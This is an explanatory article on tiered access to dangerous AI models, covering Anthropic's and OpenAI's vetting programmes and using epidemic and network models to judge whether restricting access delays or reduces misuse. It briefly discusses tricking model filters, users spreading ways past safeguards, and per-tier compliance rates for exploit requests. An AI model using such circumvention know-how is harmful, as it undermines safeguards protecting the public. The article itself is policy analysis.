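# Tiered access to powerful AI models and its effect on later misuse and spread

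## What tiered access to powerful AI models is

Tiered access means giving different groups of users different AI models, features or safeguards according to who they are and what they do. A large test of the idea began on 7 April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would give access to about fifty organisations instead of releasing the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme, lists eleven companies and foundations as launch partners alongside Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations in the programme build or maintain software that many people depend on. Anthropic limited access because the model was skilled at breaking into computers. It had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including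 some in every major operating system and web browser, and expected other developers to reach the same level before long. The chosen organisations were to use the time before then to repair their software.

OpenAI runs similar programmes for computer security and biology. It is still unclear whether such limits reduce, merely delay, or increase the harm people later do with these models.

### Some terms from computer security

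A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability in an attack. Developing one can take a lot of skill, because a single flaw often gives an attacker little and several have to be combined. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

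A patch is the corrected code. There is usually a delay, called the patch gap, between when a fix becomes public and when it reaches users. During this gap, an attacker can study the fix to learn what was broken. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so it has no patch. Security researchers describe a zero-day that attackers are already using as exploited "in the wild".

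Defenders need much the same skills as attackers, so these skills are called "dual use". Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems with permission, and many keep a "red team" of their own staff who play the attacker. A hired tester and a thief may type the same request for an exploit. Developers cannot tell them apart by the wording, which is why they want to know who the user is.

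Developers limit what a model will do by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Both safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people, which can happen through open-weight releases, leaks, copying or independent development. Misuse is the use of a model to cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack.

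### Three arrangements that share a name

In its first months, Project Glasswing gave access first to organisations that Anthropic chose for their reach. When Anthropic added about 150 more in June, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A network theorist would call such organisations hubs, members with far more connections than most. Anthropic meant to exclude everyone else only temporarily, which makes this a staged release, one that widens access in steps. Its purpose is to give vetted defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers get a similar one. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

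A developer or a government can also do roughly the reverse by keeping a model on sale but denying access to particular users or integrators. An integrator is a company that builds a model into its own product or resells access, and so passes it on to many others. Members of OpenAI's security programme may not resell their access or embed it in a product for customers, under rules that OpenAI updated in November 2026. Governments can restrict access through export controls, as the US government did in June 2026 in a directive on two Anthropic models. A company that is shut out may switch to a substitute, often one with fewer controls. This is called displacement, and it matters far more here than in a short staged release, where those excluded can wait.

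Under the remaining arrangement, everyone gets the model but only vetted users get its riskiest abilities. A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose the developer or a government has checked beforehand. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that it put on general sale while blocking dual-use security work, as it explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic's later public models also have safeguards that stop most security work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

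These arrangements have different weak points. An outsider needs a member's account or an accomplice inside to reach a model that only fifty organisations can use, but someone who wants the blocked abilities of a public model already has an account and only needs to trick the filter. Programmes also move from one arrangement to another. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the members of Glasswing into the top tier of a general verification scheme, which turned their early access into ongoing access.

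Researchers were studying how to choose between such arrangements well before Mythos. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The gradient measures how much of a system the developer releases, but offers less guidance on who should receive it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses that question. It proposes "differential access" to AI with cyber abilities, with three settings that grow stricter as the capability grows more dangerous: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. A developer picks the setting based on the model's abilities and the defenders' role and maturity. Defenders keep priority even under the strictest setting, because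 they will need time to prepare for attackers who get the same capabilities elsewhere.

An access matrix is a grid with models down the side, groups of users along the top, and the safeguards for each combination in the cells. OpenAI now publishes one for its security programme, with columns for ordinary users and two vetted tiers.

### How a tier works

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers of access. A small penetration-testing firm that finds Claude models blocking its work would want the middle tier, Red Team Access. An administrator of the firm's account applies once for everyone. The firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the administrator shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. If the firm uses Claude through a cloud company, the administrator also runs a command to prove control of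 the cloud account. Anthropic's published list of things to prepare does not mention the firm's owners or shareholders, though the business check may well identify them.

The firm must next show that it does the work it claims to do. A well-known firm can point to full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, a testing accreditation, or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without any of these needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months. None of this is hard for a real firm to provide. A patient criminal group could perhaps assemble it too, but much of the check's value comes from the effort and expense this would take.

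The firm then describes what it will use Claude for and attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins and devices it controls, and runs background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks, though high demand was slowing its replies in late 2026. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. Anthropic sets no target response time for the highest tier, because it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

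OpenAI has similar requirements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those used in banking. They must also sign in with a physical security key. Anyone who doesn't loses their trusted status and goes back to the ordinary model.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* uses contract terms to cover what the checks cannot. The customer warrants that everything in its application is true and promises to report any material change. It may give access only to its own staff who need it. It must tell OpenAI at once if it suspects that someone else is using its credentials, and it is responsible for whatever anyone does with them. If a third party suffers damage from a breach of the terms, the customer pays, without the usual cap on its liability.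 This uncapped liability gives a large company a strong reason to monitor its employees, but it will not deter a shell company with no assets.

Vetting an integrator does not establish whether its customers can be trusted. Anthropic deals with this mainly by limiting what those customers can receive. A vetted security firm may have its own staff use Claude on a client's behalf if Anthropic has approved each service separately and the client receives only finished work, not the model's raw output. The firm may also apply to sell a product for defensive work in which the customer cannot direct the model. A customer of that product might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask for an exploit. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model freely. OpenAI's standard terms bar companies from passing access on to others, and it sends those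 with customer-facing plans to a separate partner programme.

Approval brings more monitoring, because Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that people can review what its automated systems flag. But an organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models may keep that exemption for internal use, so Anthropic has the least visibility into some of its most trusted customers.

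Vetted users then get weaker safeguards, and how much weaker depends greatly on the tier. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complied with a set of advanced requests the company wrote, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users. For members of the lower vetted tier, Daybreak Blue, it ran without its outer filters and complied with 2.0%. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and open only to the upper tier, Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Anthropic's tiers have a similar jump. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for the lowest vetted tier and none for Red Team Access,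 where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards.

These tests show that the lower vetted tier is nearly as restricted as the public product for advanced attack work, so who can use the models for that work depends almost entirely on the checks for the tier above. Both companies ran the tests themselves and used demanding tasks, so the figures do not show how often the filters interfere with everyday defence.

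The final element is revocation. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund. Both companies can do this because the models never leave their control. Revocation does not remove an exploit the user has already saved. OpenAI writes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

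### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's first security programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI had added further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. By June, OpenAI described three levels of access, all based on GPT‑5.5. These were the public version, a version with looser safeguards, and the specialised GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The programme is now called Daybreak.

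OpenAI's GPT‑Rosalind is a family of biology models for research on drugs, genes and proteins. It launched for qualified companies in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants had to show legitimate research with a clear public benefit, internal controls against misuse, and a secure environment with approved users only. A later help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes two tiers, Discovery and Research, with stricter monitoring in the lower tier. OpenAI also vets organisations that want to use its general models for biological work, through a separate form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

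| Tier | What it opens | Who can apply | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default cap on an organisation's users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |
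| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models | Organisations and individuals | Physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | GPT‑5.6 Cyber; fewer refusals on the newest general models | Organisations | Stronger verification |
| OpenAI: GPT‑6 Cyber | The newest specialised security model | Daybreak Red organisations | Second approval for this model alone |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Discovery | Everyday biological research with an older model | Organisations | Internal use only |
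| OpenAI: Rosalind Research | Advanced biological research, including GPT‑6 Rosalind | Organisations | Internal use only; further review |

Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, but on GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Sol and the stronger Astra models they face the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working to change this for Astra. So far, each new generation has widened the gap in access between lightly and heavily vetted defenders.

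GPT‑6 Cyber is an example from the upper end. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one step above the "High" rating of GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, and at first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers.

The main dates of 2026 run as follows.

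- **February:** OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and withholds Mythos Preview from general release.
- **16 April:** OpenAI launches GPT‑Rosalind for qualified US companies.
- **May:** OpenAI launches Daybreak, by the account in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
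- **22 June:** OpenAI announces the full version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in *Daybreak* (2026).
- **10 August:** OpenAI opens Daybreak Blue and Red. Days earlier it had delayed its Astra model, whose hacking abilities had reached the critical level in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).
- **21 August:** Anthropic puts Mythos 5 behind its own code-scanning product and announces plans to do the same in partners' tools.
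- **11 September:** OpenAI makes GPT‑Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide.
- **6 October:** Anthropic introduces its three verification tiers.
- **5 November:** OpenAI releases GPT‑6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers.
- **15 December:** Anthropic's stricter login rules for Defense Access are due to take effect.

### When misuse comes, and how much of it

People who defend or attack these programmes often run together two outcomes: the date at which misuse arrives and the total amount of it. They can move separately. Let *m(t)* be the number of harmful acts per month, *t* months after a model is ready. The total by month *T* is then

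*M(T)* = ∫₀ᵀ *m(t)* d*t*.

Suppose a restriction only delays all events by *d* months. The total by month *T* becomes *M(T − d)*, which cannot be higher than without the restriction and will usually be lower. An early count will therefore make the restriction look successful, regardless of what happens later.

How a delay in attackers' access affects total misuse depends on the kind of misuse. In a hypothetical case where attackers would carry out 50 attacks a month indefinitely, a six-month delay permanently prevents 300 attacks. In another, where they have a stock of 1,000 vulnerabilities and use each one once, they eventually carry out 1,000 attacks with or without the delay. That total falls only if something changes during the delay, such as defenders repairing 400 of the flaws. Total misuse can also rise, because excluded users may switch permanently to a substitute without safeguards,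 and a rush of published fixes may point attackers to flaws that most users have not yet patched.

Any claim about how tiered access affects misuse or spread also needs a comparison, either with a world where everyone gets the model on the same day without limits or with one where everyone faces the same limits. The assessment of Glasswing depends on which is used. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview openly in April, attackers and defenders would have got it at the same time. If it had kept the model from every outside organisation, no partner could have leaked or abused it, but partners also couldn't have used it to repair their software. The choice of comparison matters for the safeguards on GPT‑5.6 too. Without tiers, OpenAI would have had to give everyone either the model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests or the one that completes 1.5%.

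Showing that limits work better when aimed at influential users takes more evidence than showing that limits work. A study has to compare limits on hubs with equally strict limits on users in general, because if misuse falls after a developer cuts off one large integrator, cutting off any group with as much traffic might have had the same effect. Other developers would also keep developing models under any of these policies. If Anthropic was right in June 2026 about its rivals, many of them would have Mythos-class models by mid-2027 whichever policy it had chosen, so the benefit of any one company's restriction has to come largely from what people do before then.

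## Contagion models of holding back well-connected users

Epidemiologists have long studied a problem much like the one developers face with a dangerous model. Health authorities have to decide whom to isolate or vaccinate first, when to begin and how long to continue, and their choices affect both the timing of an epidemic and how many people eventually fall ill. The same mathematics works for rumours and computer viruses. It could also describe how users teach each other a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, or how an attack spreads from each company it hits to that company's customers. However, these contagion models were not designed for AI, and they fit it badly in some important ways.

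### The SIR model

The simplest contagion model, SIR, divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people can still catch the disease, infectious people have it and pass it on, and removed people have had it and can no longer catch it or spread it. Let *S*, *I* and *R* be the shares of the population in each group, β the rate at which infectious people infect others, and γ the rate at which they recover. Then

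d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*, d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*, d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*.

The ratio *R0* = β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. As the susceptible fraction *S* falls, each case infects only *R0*·*S* others on average, and the epidemic shrinks once this number drops below one. With *R0* = 2, that happens when half the population is no longer susceptible, which is the herd immunity threshold. Many people are still infectious at that point and infect others, so the share of the population ever infected ends well above half.

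Chikina and Pegden (2020), in *Failure of monotonicity in epidemic models*, give a short derivation of that total. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and leaves d*S*/d*R* = −*R0*·*S*, whose solution is an exponential. When the epidemic is over nobody is infectious, so everyone is either still susceptible or removed. If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the share *z* who ever catch the disease satisfies the final-size equation

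*z* = 1 − exp(−*R0*·*z*).

*z* has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. It is about 58% for *R0* = 1.5, 80% for *R0* = 2 and 94% for *R0* = 3. Time does not appear in the equation, so an epidemic that starts six months late infects the same share of people as one that starts today. This is the pure delay described in the previous section, which lowers early counts but not the eventual total.

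### Why hubs matter

The basic SIR model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. On a network, people can infect only those they have links to, and some have far more links than others. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, a paper that solved the SIR model exactly on such networks, gives the point at which large outbreaks become possible. Let *T* be the probability that an infectious person infects a given neighbour before recovering, and *k* the number of links a person has. Angle brackets stand for an average over everyone. A large outbreak can happen only if *T* is above the threshold

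*T*c = ⟨*k*⟩ / (⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩).

The formula squares the number of links because hubs are both more likely to catch the disease and able to pass it to more people. Early on, a person with forty links is twenty times as likely to catch it as a person with two, and then has thirty-nine other people to pass it to instead of one. *A General Framework for Complex Network Applications* (2015) describes some networks whose largest hubs are so large that ⟨*k*²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold then falls to zero, and even a barely contagious disease can break out. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), the formula is exact only for networks without closed loops. Real networks have many, since two friends of one person are often friends with each other.

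If 95% of users have 2 links each and 5% have 40, the average number of links is 3.9 and the average of the squared number of links is 83.8, so the threshold is 3.9/79.9, or about 5%. Without the 5% who are hubs, the remaining users lose about half of their links, and someone who learns the trick from a neighbour has on average only about 0.5 other neighbours to pass it to. The trick then eventually stops spreading, even if every user passes it to all their neighbours.

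In this network, cutting off hubs limits spread more than cutting off a random group of users with as much traffic. The hubs hold 51% of all link ends, so a fair comparison is removing 51% of users at random.

| Users removed | Share of link ends removed | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.9% |
| 5% at random | 5% | 5.1% |
| 51% at random | 51% | 10% |
| All hubs (5% of users) | 51% | No large outbreak possible |

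Preventing a large outbreak requires removing most of the hubs, but not all of them. If *T* is 20% and no one is removed, an outbreak reaches about a quarter of all users, including nearly every hub. Preventing it requires removing about 76% of users at random, or about 77% of the hubs, who make up less than 4% of users. If a quarter of the hubs keep their access, a large outbreak is still possible.

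These numbers come from an invented network, but studies of more realistic networks support the same conclusion. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Immunization of complex networks* that networks with extremely large hubs remain vulnerable to major epidemics even when an unrealistically high share of members, chosen at random, is immune. Immunising the best-connected members first sharply reduced the risk. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* estimates that, in one standard model of a network with hubs, immunising the best-connected members, about 16% of the total, is enough to stop the spread.

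People can also be active on several platforms. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Containing rumors spreading on correlated multiplex networks*, simulated a rumour on two platforms with the same users but different links, and blocked some users before it started. They ranked users by multiplying their numbers of links on the two platforms. Blocking high-ranked users reduced the rumour's reach and raised the threshold for it to spread, while preferentially blocking low-ranked users was worse than blocking at random on most networks. A developer who sees only its own customers could easily get this ranking wrong, because a small customer may have a large following elsewhere.

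Real online networks can be very concentrated. In *On the Behaviour of Deviant Communities in Online Social Networks*, Coletto, Aiello and colleagues (2016) studied adult content on the blogging site Tumblr. The accounts that posted it made up about 0.7% of a sample of the site's resharing network, and their material reached at least 450 times as many users. The researchers concluded that removing a few core accounts would badly disrupt its spread. However, their data came from a network from which no accounts had been removed, so the study does not show how the audience would have responded.

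All of these results apply only while the hubs stay out. The threshold depends on the network as it is now, not on earlier restrictions. When the hubs in the example return, the threshold goes back to 5%, and if even one user still knows the trick, it can spread to the same quarter of users as before. *The structure and function of complex networks* points out that this way of solving the model gives the size of an outbreak but not its course over time, which requires the ordinary equations.

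### A temporary cut cannot backfire by itself

People often say that holding something back only stores up a bigger outbreak for later. In the plain SIR model this is false, and the proof is short. Suppose a restriction lowers the reproduction number from *R0* to *R1* for a while, and let Δ be the share of the population who recover during that time. Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*, show that the final-size equation becomes

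*z* = 1 − exp(−*R0*·*z* + (*R0* − *R1*)·Δ).

The added term cannot be negative, so for any *z* the right-hand side is at most what it was without the restriction. For every *z* above the unrestricted total, the old right-hand side was already smaller than *z*, so the new one is too, and the equation has no solution above the old total. The restriction therefore either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

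The size of the benefit depends on Δ. If the restriction comes so early that almost nobody has the disease, Δ is close to zero and the total barely changes. If the restriction lowers *R0* from 2 to 1 and 20% of people recover while it is in place, the total falls from 80% to about 70%.

*Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (Britton and Leskelä, 2022) proves the same result for restrictions that vary in strength or are lifted and reimposed, as long as their strength, added up over time, is finite. It also shows that with *R0* = 3, 94.0% of people catch the disease if nobody intervenes, and at least 66.6% catch it under any restriction that eventually ends, because the disease can start growing again whenever the population is short of herd immunity.

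### Starting too early

The belief that early restrictions backfire probably comes partly from a different comparison, between earlier and later lockdowns. Britton and Leskelä simulated a lockdown that cut transmission by 75% in a population of ten million, with a thousand initial cases, an *R0* of 3 and an average infectious period of five days. The best 20-day lockdown began on day 23.6. Starting seven days earlier and ending on the same day led to 19.7% more infections, even though the lockdown was longer.

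| Lockdown | Share ever infected |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| Day 16.6 to day 43.6 | 90.7% |
| Day 23.6 to day 43.6 | 75.8% |
| 27 days, starting on day 23.4 | 72.3% |

The early lockdown was worse than a well-timed one but slightly better than none. It stopped the disease when few people had been infected, so most were still susceptible when the lockdown ended, and a second wave followed. Britton and Leskelä also proved that extending a lockdown at the end never does this kind of harm. Fujiwara and colleagues write that starting an intervention too early can increase the final number of infections, but they too are comparing it with better timing. Their equation rules out a larger total than with no intervention.

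Acting late is a greater risk when the goal is to reduce an epidemic's peak rather than its total. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, found that a well-timed 28-day intervention cut the peak from about 30% of the population infectious at once to under 15%, with *R0* = 3 and an infectious period of 14 days. Starting a week late hardly reduced the peak at all. Starting a week early led to a slower, smaller second wave and left the authorities time to correct their mistake. For a security team that can handle only so many attacks in a week, the peak may matter more than the total.

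### What it takes to enlarge the total

A delay can do worse than doing nothing only if something is added to the plain model, such as transmission that rises over time for reasons unrelated to the restriction. Chikina and Pegden compare two epidemics in which *R0* starts at 1.5 and 1 respectively, then rises to 2 in both after 100 infectious periods. The epidemic with less early transmission ends up larger. When *R0* starts at 1.5, an early outbreak infects about 58% of people, leaving too few susceptible for another outbreak when transmission rises. Almost everyone is still susceptible at that point if *R0* starts at 1, and about 80% then catch the disease.

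Even lowering transmission at every moment can increase the total number of people infected. When Chikina and Pegden lowered *R0* from 1.4 to 1.1 before time 100 and from 2.2 to 1.9 afterwards, nearly 40% more people caught the disease. They proved that this cannot happen if the lower of the two rates never rises, and Britton and Leskelä extended the proof to cases where the higher one never rises. So in this model a restriction can increase the total only if transmission would have risen at some point without it.

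This is quite plausible with AI, because models improve and more people learn to use them. For example, without any restriction, an attack that spreads between companies with *R0* = 2 hits about 80% of them, assuming that victims repair the flaw afterwards. If attackers' tools later improve so that *R0* becomes 3, each new case would infect only about 0.6 other companies on average, because few are still exposed, and the attack would die out. But if a restriction delays the whole outbreak until after the tools have improved, every company is still exposed and the attack hits 94%.

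The delay also gives companies time to protect themselves. If a share *p* of them do so before the attack begins, the total satisfies

*z* = (1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−3*z*)).

Protecting 5% of companies lowers the total hit to 88%, protecting about 12% brings it back to 80%, and protecting 20% lowers it to 70%. If *R0* had started at 1.2, the early outbreak would have hit only 31% of companies, too few to stop a second outbreak once *R0* reached 3. The two outbreaks together would have hit about 87%, so the delay would break even if about 6% of companies protected themselves in the meantime. A delay is riskiest when the early outbreak would have hit two-thirds of companies, just enough to prevent a second. About 23% of companies would then have to protect themselves for the delay to break even. The next section covers how quickly defenders can repair software in the time they gain.

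*Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Epidemiological Models on Networks* (Gutfraind, 2010) describes a similar effect with vaccines. Vaccination can prevent an early outbreak whose survivors would have blocked a later, more transmissible strain. But Gutfraind proved that if a network and its transmission probabilities do not change over time, making transmission easier never reduces the average outbreak size. Permanently removing hubs from such a network therefore cannot enlarge the outbreak on average.

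Treating someone can increase infections if other people react to the cases they see. In another of Gutfraind's models, anyone who sees at least two infected neighbours breaks off all contact. On one small network, when transmission is nearly certain, treating a single person leads to more infections because the others no longer see enough cases to break off contact. Early misuse of AI models could similarly serve as a warning, and a restriction that prevents most of it might leave companies complacent. Gutfraind could not say how often treatment has this effect in practice. On a real social network, infections still grew as transmission rose, and breaking off contact only slowed that growth.

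New susceptible people can also increase the total number of cases. In *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020) modelled a disease that is always present in a population where births keep adding people without immunity. With *R0* = 5, a control that halved transmission for a year nearly eliminated the disease. A large outbreak began about six months after the control ended, and at the worst point, total cases since the start of the control were about 40% higher than they would have been without it. The excess disappeared after about two years. For perfect controls lasting less than 20 years and values of *R0* below 20, the worst excess was usually between 20% and 60%.

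The effect did not occur with vaccines, even ones whose protection was fairly short-lived. Software is a little like this population, since programmers keep writing code with new flaws. Those flaws pile up if a restriction only keeps attackers away, but a restriction acts more like a vaccine if it also gives defenders time to repair them.

### When users regroup

Restricting a network may also change its structure. In *Individual preventive measures during an epidemic may have negative population-level outcomes*, Leung, Ball and colleagues (2018) modelled an epidemic in which healthy people could cut their links to infectious neighbours. Everyone benefited if they simply dropped the link, but if they replaced it with a link to someone chosen at random, the final number of people infected could be larger than if nobody had reacted.

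This happened in simulations of a very contagious disease among 5,000 people, who each had between 0 and 10 links, mostly few, and who replaced nine links for every one they dropped. The new links carried the disease to people it would otherwise have missed, including some who had had no links before. Very fast reactions still stopped most outbreaks. Replacing links resembles displacement. If an integrator loses access and its customers go without, the restriction works as in the hub example, but if each customer finds another supplier, the new connections may reach people whom the old ones did not.

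*Control of Harmful Information Spreading on Adaptive Higher-Order Networks via Group Dissolution* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that breaks up groups containing people who spread harmful information. The main simulations had 10,000 users in 16,000 groups of three. Users in a group with two spreaders took up the information about seven times as fast as those in a group with one. Spreaders lost interest at a constant rate. Whenever the platform dissolved a group, one of the group's spreaders started a new group with two other users.

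The result depended on how infectious the information was. At a base infection rate of 0.042, just above the minimum needed for it to spread, dissolving groups faster first increased the share of users spreading it. Beyond a critical speed, that share suddenly fell to zero if few users were spreading the information at the start. At a rate of 0.05, dissolving groups faster only increased the share. These results compare faster with slower dissolution and measure how many users are spreading the information at a given time. Users can start spreading it again after losing interest, so the model has no final total like that of SIR.

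The policy was less effective when users regrouped with like-minded users. When spreaders were twice as likely to pick other spreaders for their new groups, the platform had to act faster to eliminate the information, and could do so over a narrower range of infection rates. Targeting groups with several spreaders made the policy more effective. Liu and colleagues found the same general pattern in a network built from recorded face-to-face contacts between high-school students and enlarged twentyfold. This tests the model on a more realistic network, but the students weren't responding to a platform's policy, so it doesn't test whether real users regroup as the model assumes.

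### People who wait for a trend

Kobayashi (2015), in *Trend-driven information cascades on random networks*, modelled trend-followers, who ignore their neighbours and adopt a new behaviour only when more than 18% of the whole population has done so. Most users in the model instead adopt it once more than 18% of their neighbours have. The simulations had 100,000 users, ten of whom had adopted the behaviour at the start.

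Trend-followers all adopt at once when overall adoption passes 18%, even those with no links to an adopter. Until then, they slow the spread exactly as if the same number of users had been removed at random. When 40% of users are trend-followers, a limited cascade becomes possible at an average of about 1.9 links per user. At about 2.3 links, the cascade suddenly grows to include all the trend-followers.

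When users had roughly two to three links, a moderate share of trend-followers made the average cascade larger than it was with none. With more links, trend-followers added little because cascades could already reach most people. When trend-followers made up more than about half the population, large cascades no longer occurred.

Kobayashi's model contains no restriction on access, so it cannot show that delaying access makes a later wave larger. It does show that slow early growth is weak evidence of a small final total. Some criminals may well wait until others have used a method successfully, and news coverage can reach people who never had contact with its first users. A restriction would prevent this second wave if it kept adoption permanently below the level at which these people start using the method, but not if it only slowed the rise to that level.

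### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference between disease and misuse is immunity. In the SIR model, an early lockdown can be worse than a later one only because people who have recovered protect everyone else. A criminal who has used a model for one fraud can use it for another the next day. A company that has suffered an attack may fix the flaw, but it may also leave it open or have others. Where early misuse creates no protection, allowing it has no benefit, and the argument for restricting access later rather than sooner no longer holds.

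The SIR model also assumes that the people who spread a disease are the same people it harms, but with misuse the two groups are usually different. Attackers pass methods to one another, while their victims usually pass on nothing unless an attack spreads by itself from one system to another. A final size of 80% could mean that 80% of would-be attackers have learned a method or that 80% of companies have been harmed by it, and these may call for quite different policies. Neither figure measures how often each attacker strikes or how much damage each attack does.

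Xian and colleagues note that patients recover from a disease at a rate that doesn't depend on their neighbours, but people tend to stop spreading a rumour when those around them have already heard it. Attackers may likewise stop using a method once it is common and defenders have learned to spot it.

Unlike diseases, AI capabilities can spread without contact. A developer that publishes an open-weight model makes it available to everyone on the same day, including people with few connections, and another company may develop the same capability independently. Holding back well-connected users prevents neither. It helps only against copying, resale and the sharing of methods, and its benefit may end when someone else releases a similar model.

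The identity of the hubs is also less clear. Anthropic chose the partners in Project Glasswing because many people depend on their software, but that doesn't mean the partners would pass on access to the model. A partner with millions of customers may not spread the capability at all if it uses the model only to repair its own products. An obscure reseller may be a far more important hub. A network of software dependence therefore can't be used in place of a network of who passes access to whom.

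Finally, the models need fairly precise numbers, which are hard to get for misuse. Epidemiologists can estimate *R0* by counting cases, but attackers hide what they do and often which tools they use. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, raising the infection rate by about a fifth, from 0.042 to 0.05, turned a policy that could eliminate harmful information into one that only helped it spread.

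## Models of a head start

In the contagion example where attackers' tools improve over time, a delay did more good than harm only if enough companies protected themselves during it. For software, that mostly means repairing flaws before attackers find them. A developer that gives defenders a model first is counting on them to repair flaws faster than attackers catch up. A very simple formula describes this race, but most of the factors it omits make a head start less useful.

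### The head-start formula

Suppose vetted defenders get a new model today and attackers get an equally good one after *L* months. The model can find a certain stock of flaws in the defenders' software, and the defenders repair those still open at a constant rate μ. If *F(t)* is the share still open after *t* months, then d*F*/d*t* = −μ*F*, and the share open when the attackers catch up is

*F(L)* = exp(−μ*L*).

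The repair rate μ is easier to picture as a half-life. If defenders take *h* months to repair half of the open flaws, then μ = ln 2/*h* and the formula becomes *F(L)* = 2^(−*L*/*h*). A six-month head start leaves 25% of the flaws open if the half-life is three months, and 71% if it is twelve months.

| Half-life of flaws | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
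| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters, so repairing flaws twice as fast is worth as much as doubling the head start.

A head start of this kind reduces total misuse as well as delaying it. Suppose that after getting the model, attackers exploit open flaws at a rate *a* while defenders keep repairing them at rate μ. Attackers reach a given open flaw first with probability *a*/(*a* + μ), so after a head start of length *L*, the share of all flaws they ever exploit is exp(−μ*L*)·*a*/(*a* + μ). If both sides work at the same pace and the half-life is three months, attackers exploit half of the flaws after an open release but only one in eight after a six-month head start.

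The formula assumes that vetted defenders can repair every flaw. If only half of the flaws are in software they can repair, a head start leaves about 63% of flaws open instead of 25%. No one knows *L* in advance either, because the head start ends with whichever comes first: the developer's own wider release, a rival's model, an open-weight model or a leak. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats both the defenders' and the attackers' progress as random, and counts a private window as useful only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If *L* averages six months but follows an exponential distribution, the expected share of flaws still open is 42% instead of 25%, because short head starts raise the share more than long ones lower it.

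### New flaws and fixes that nobody installs

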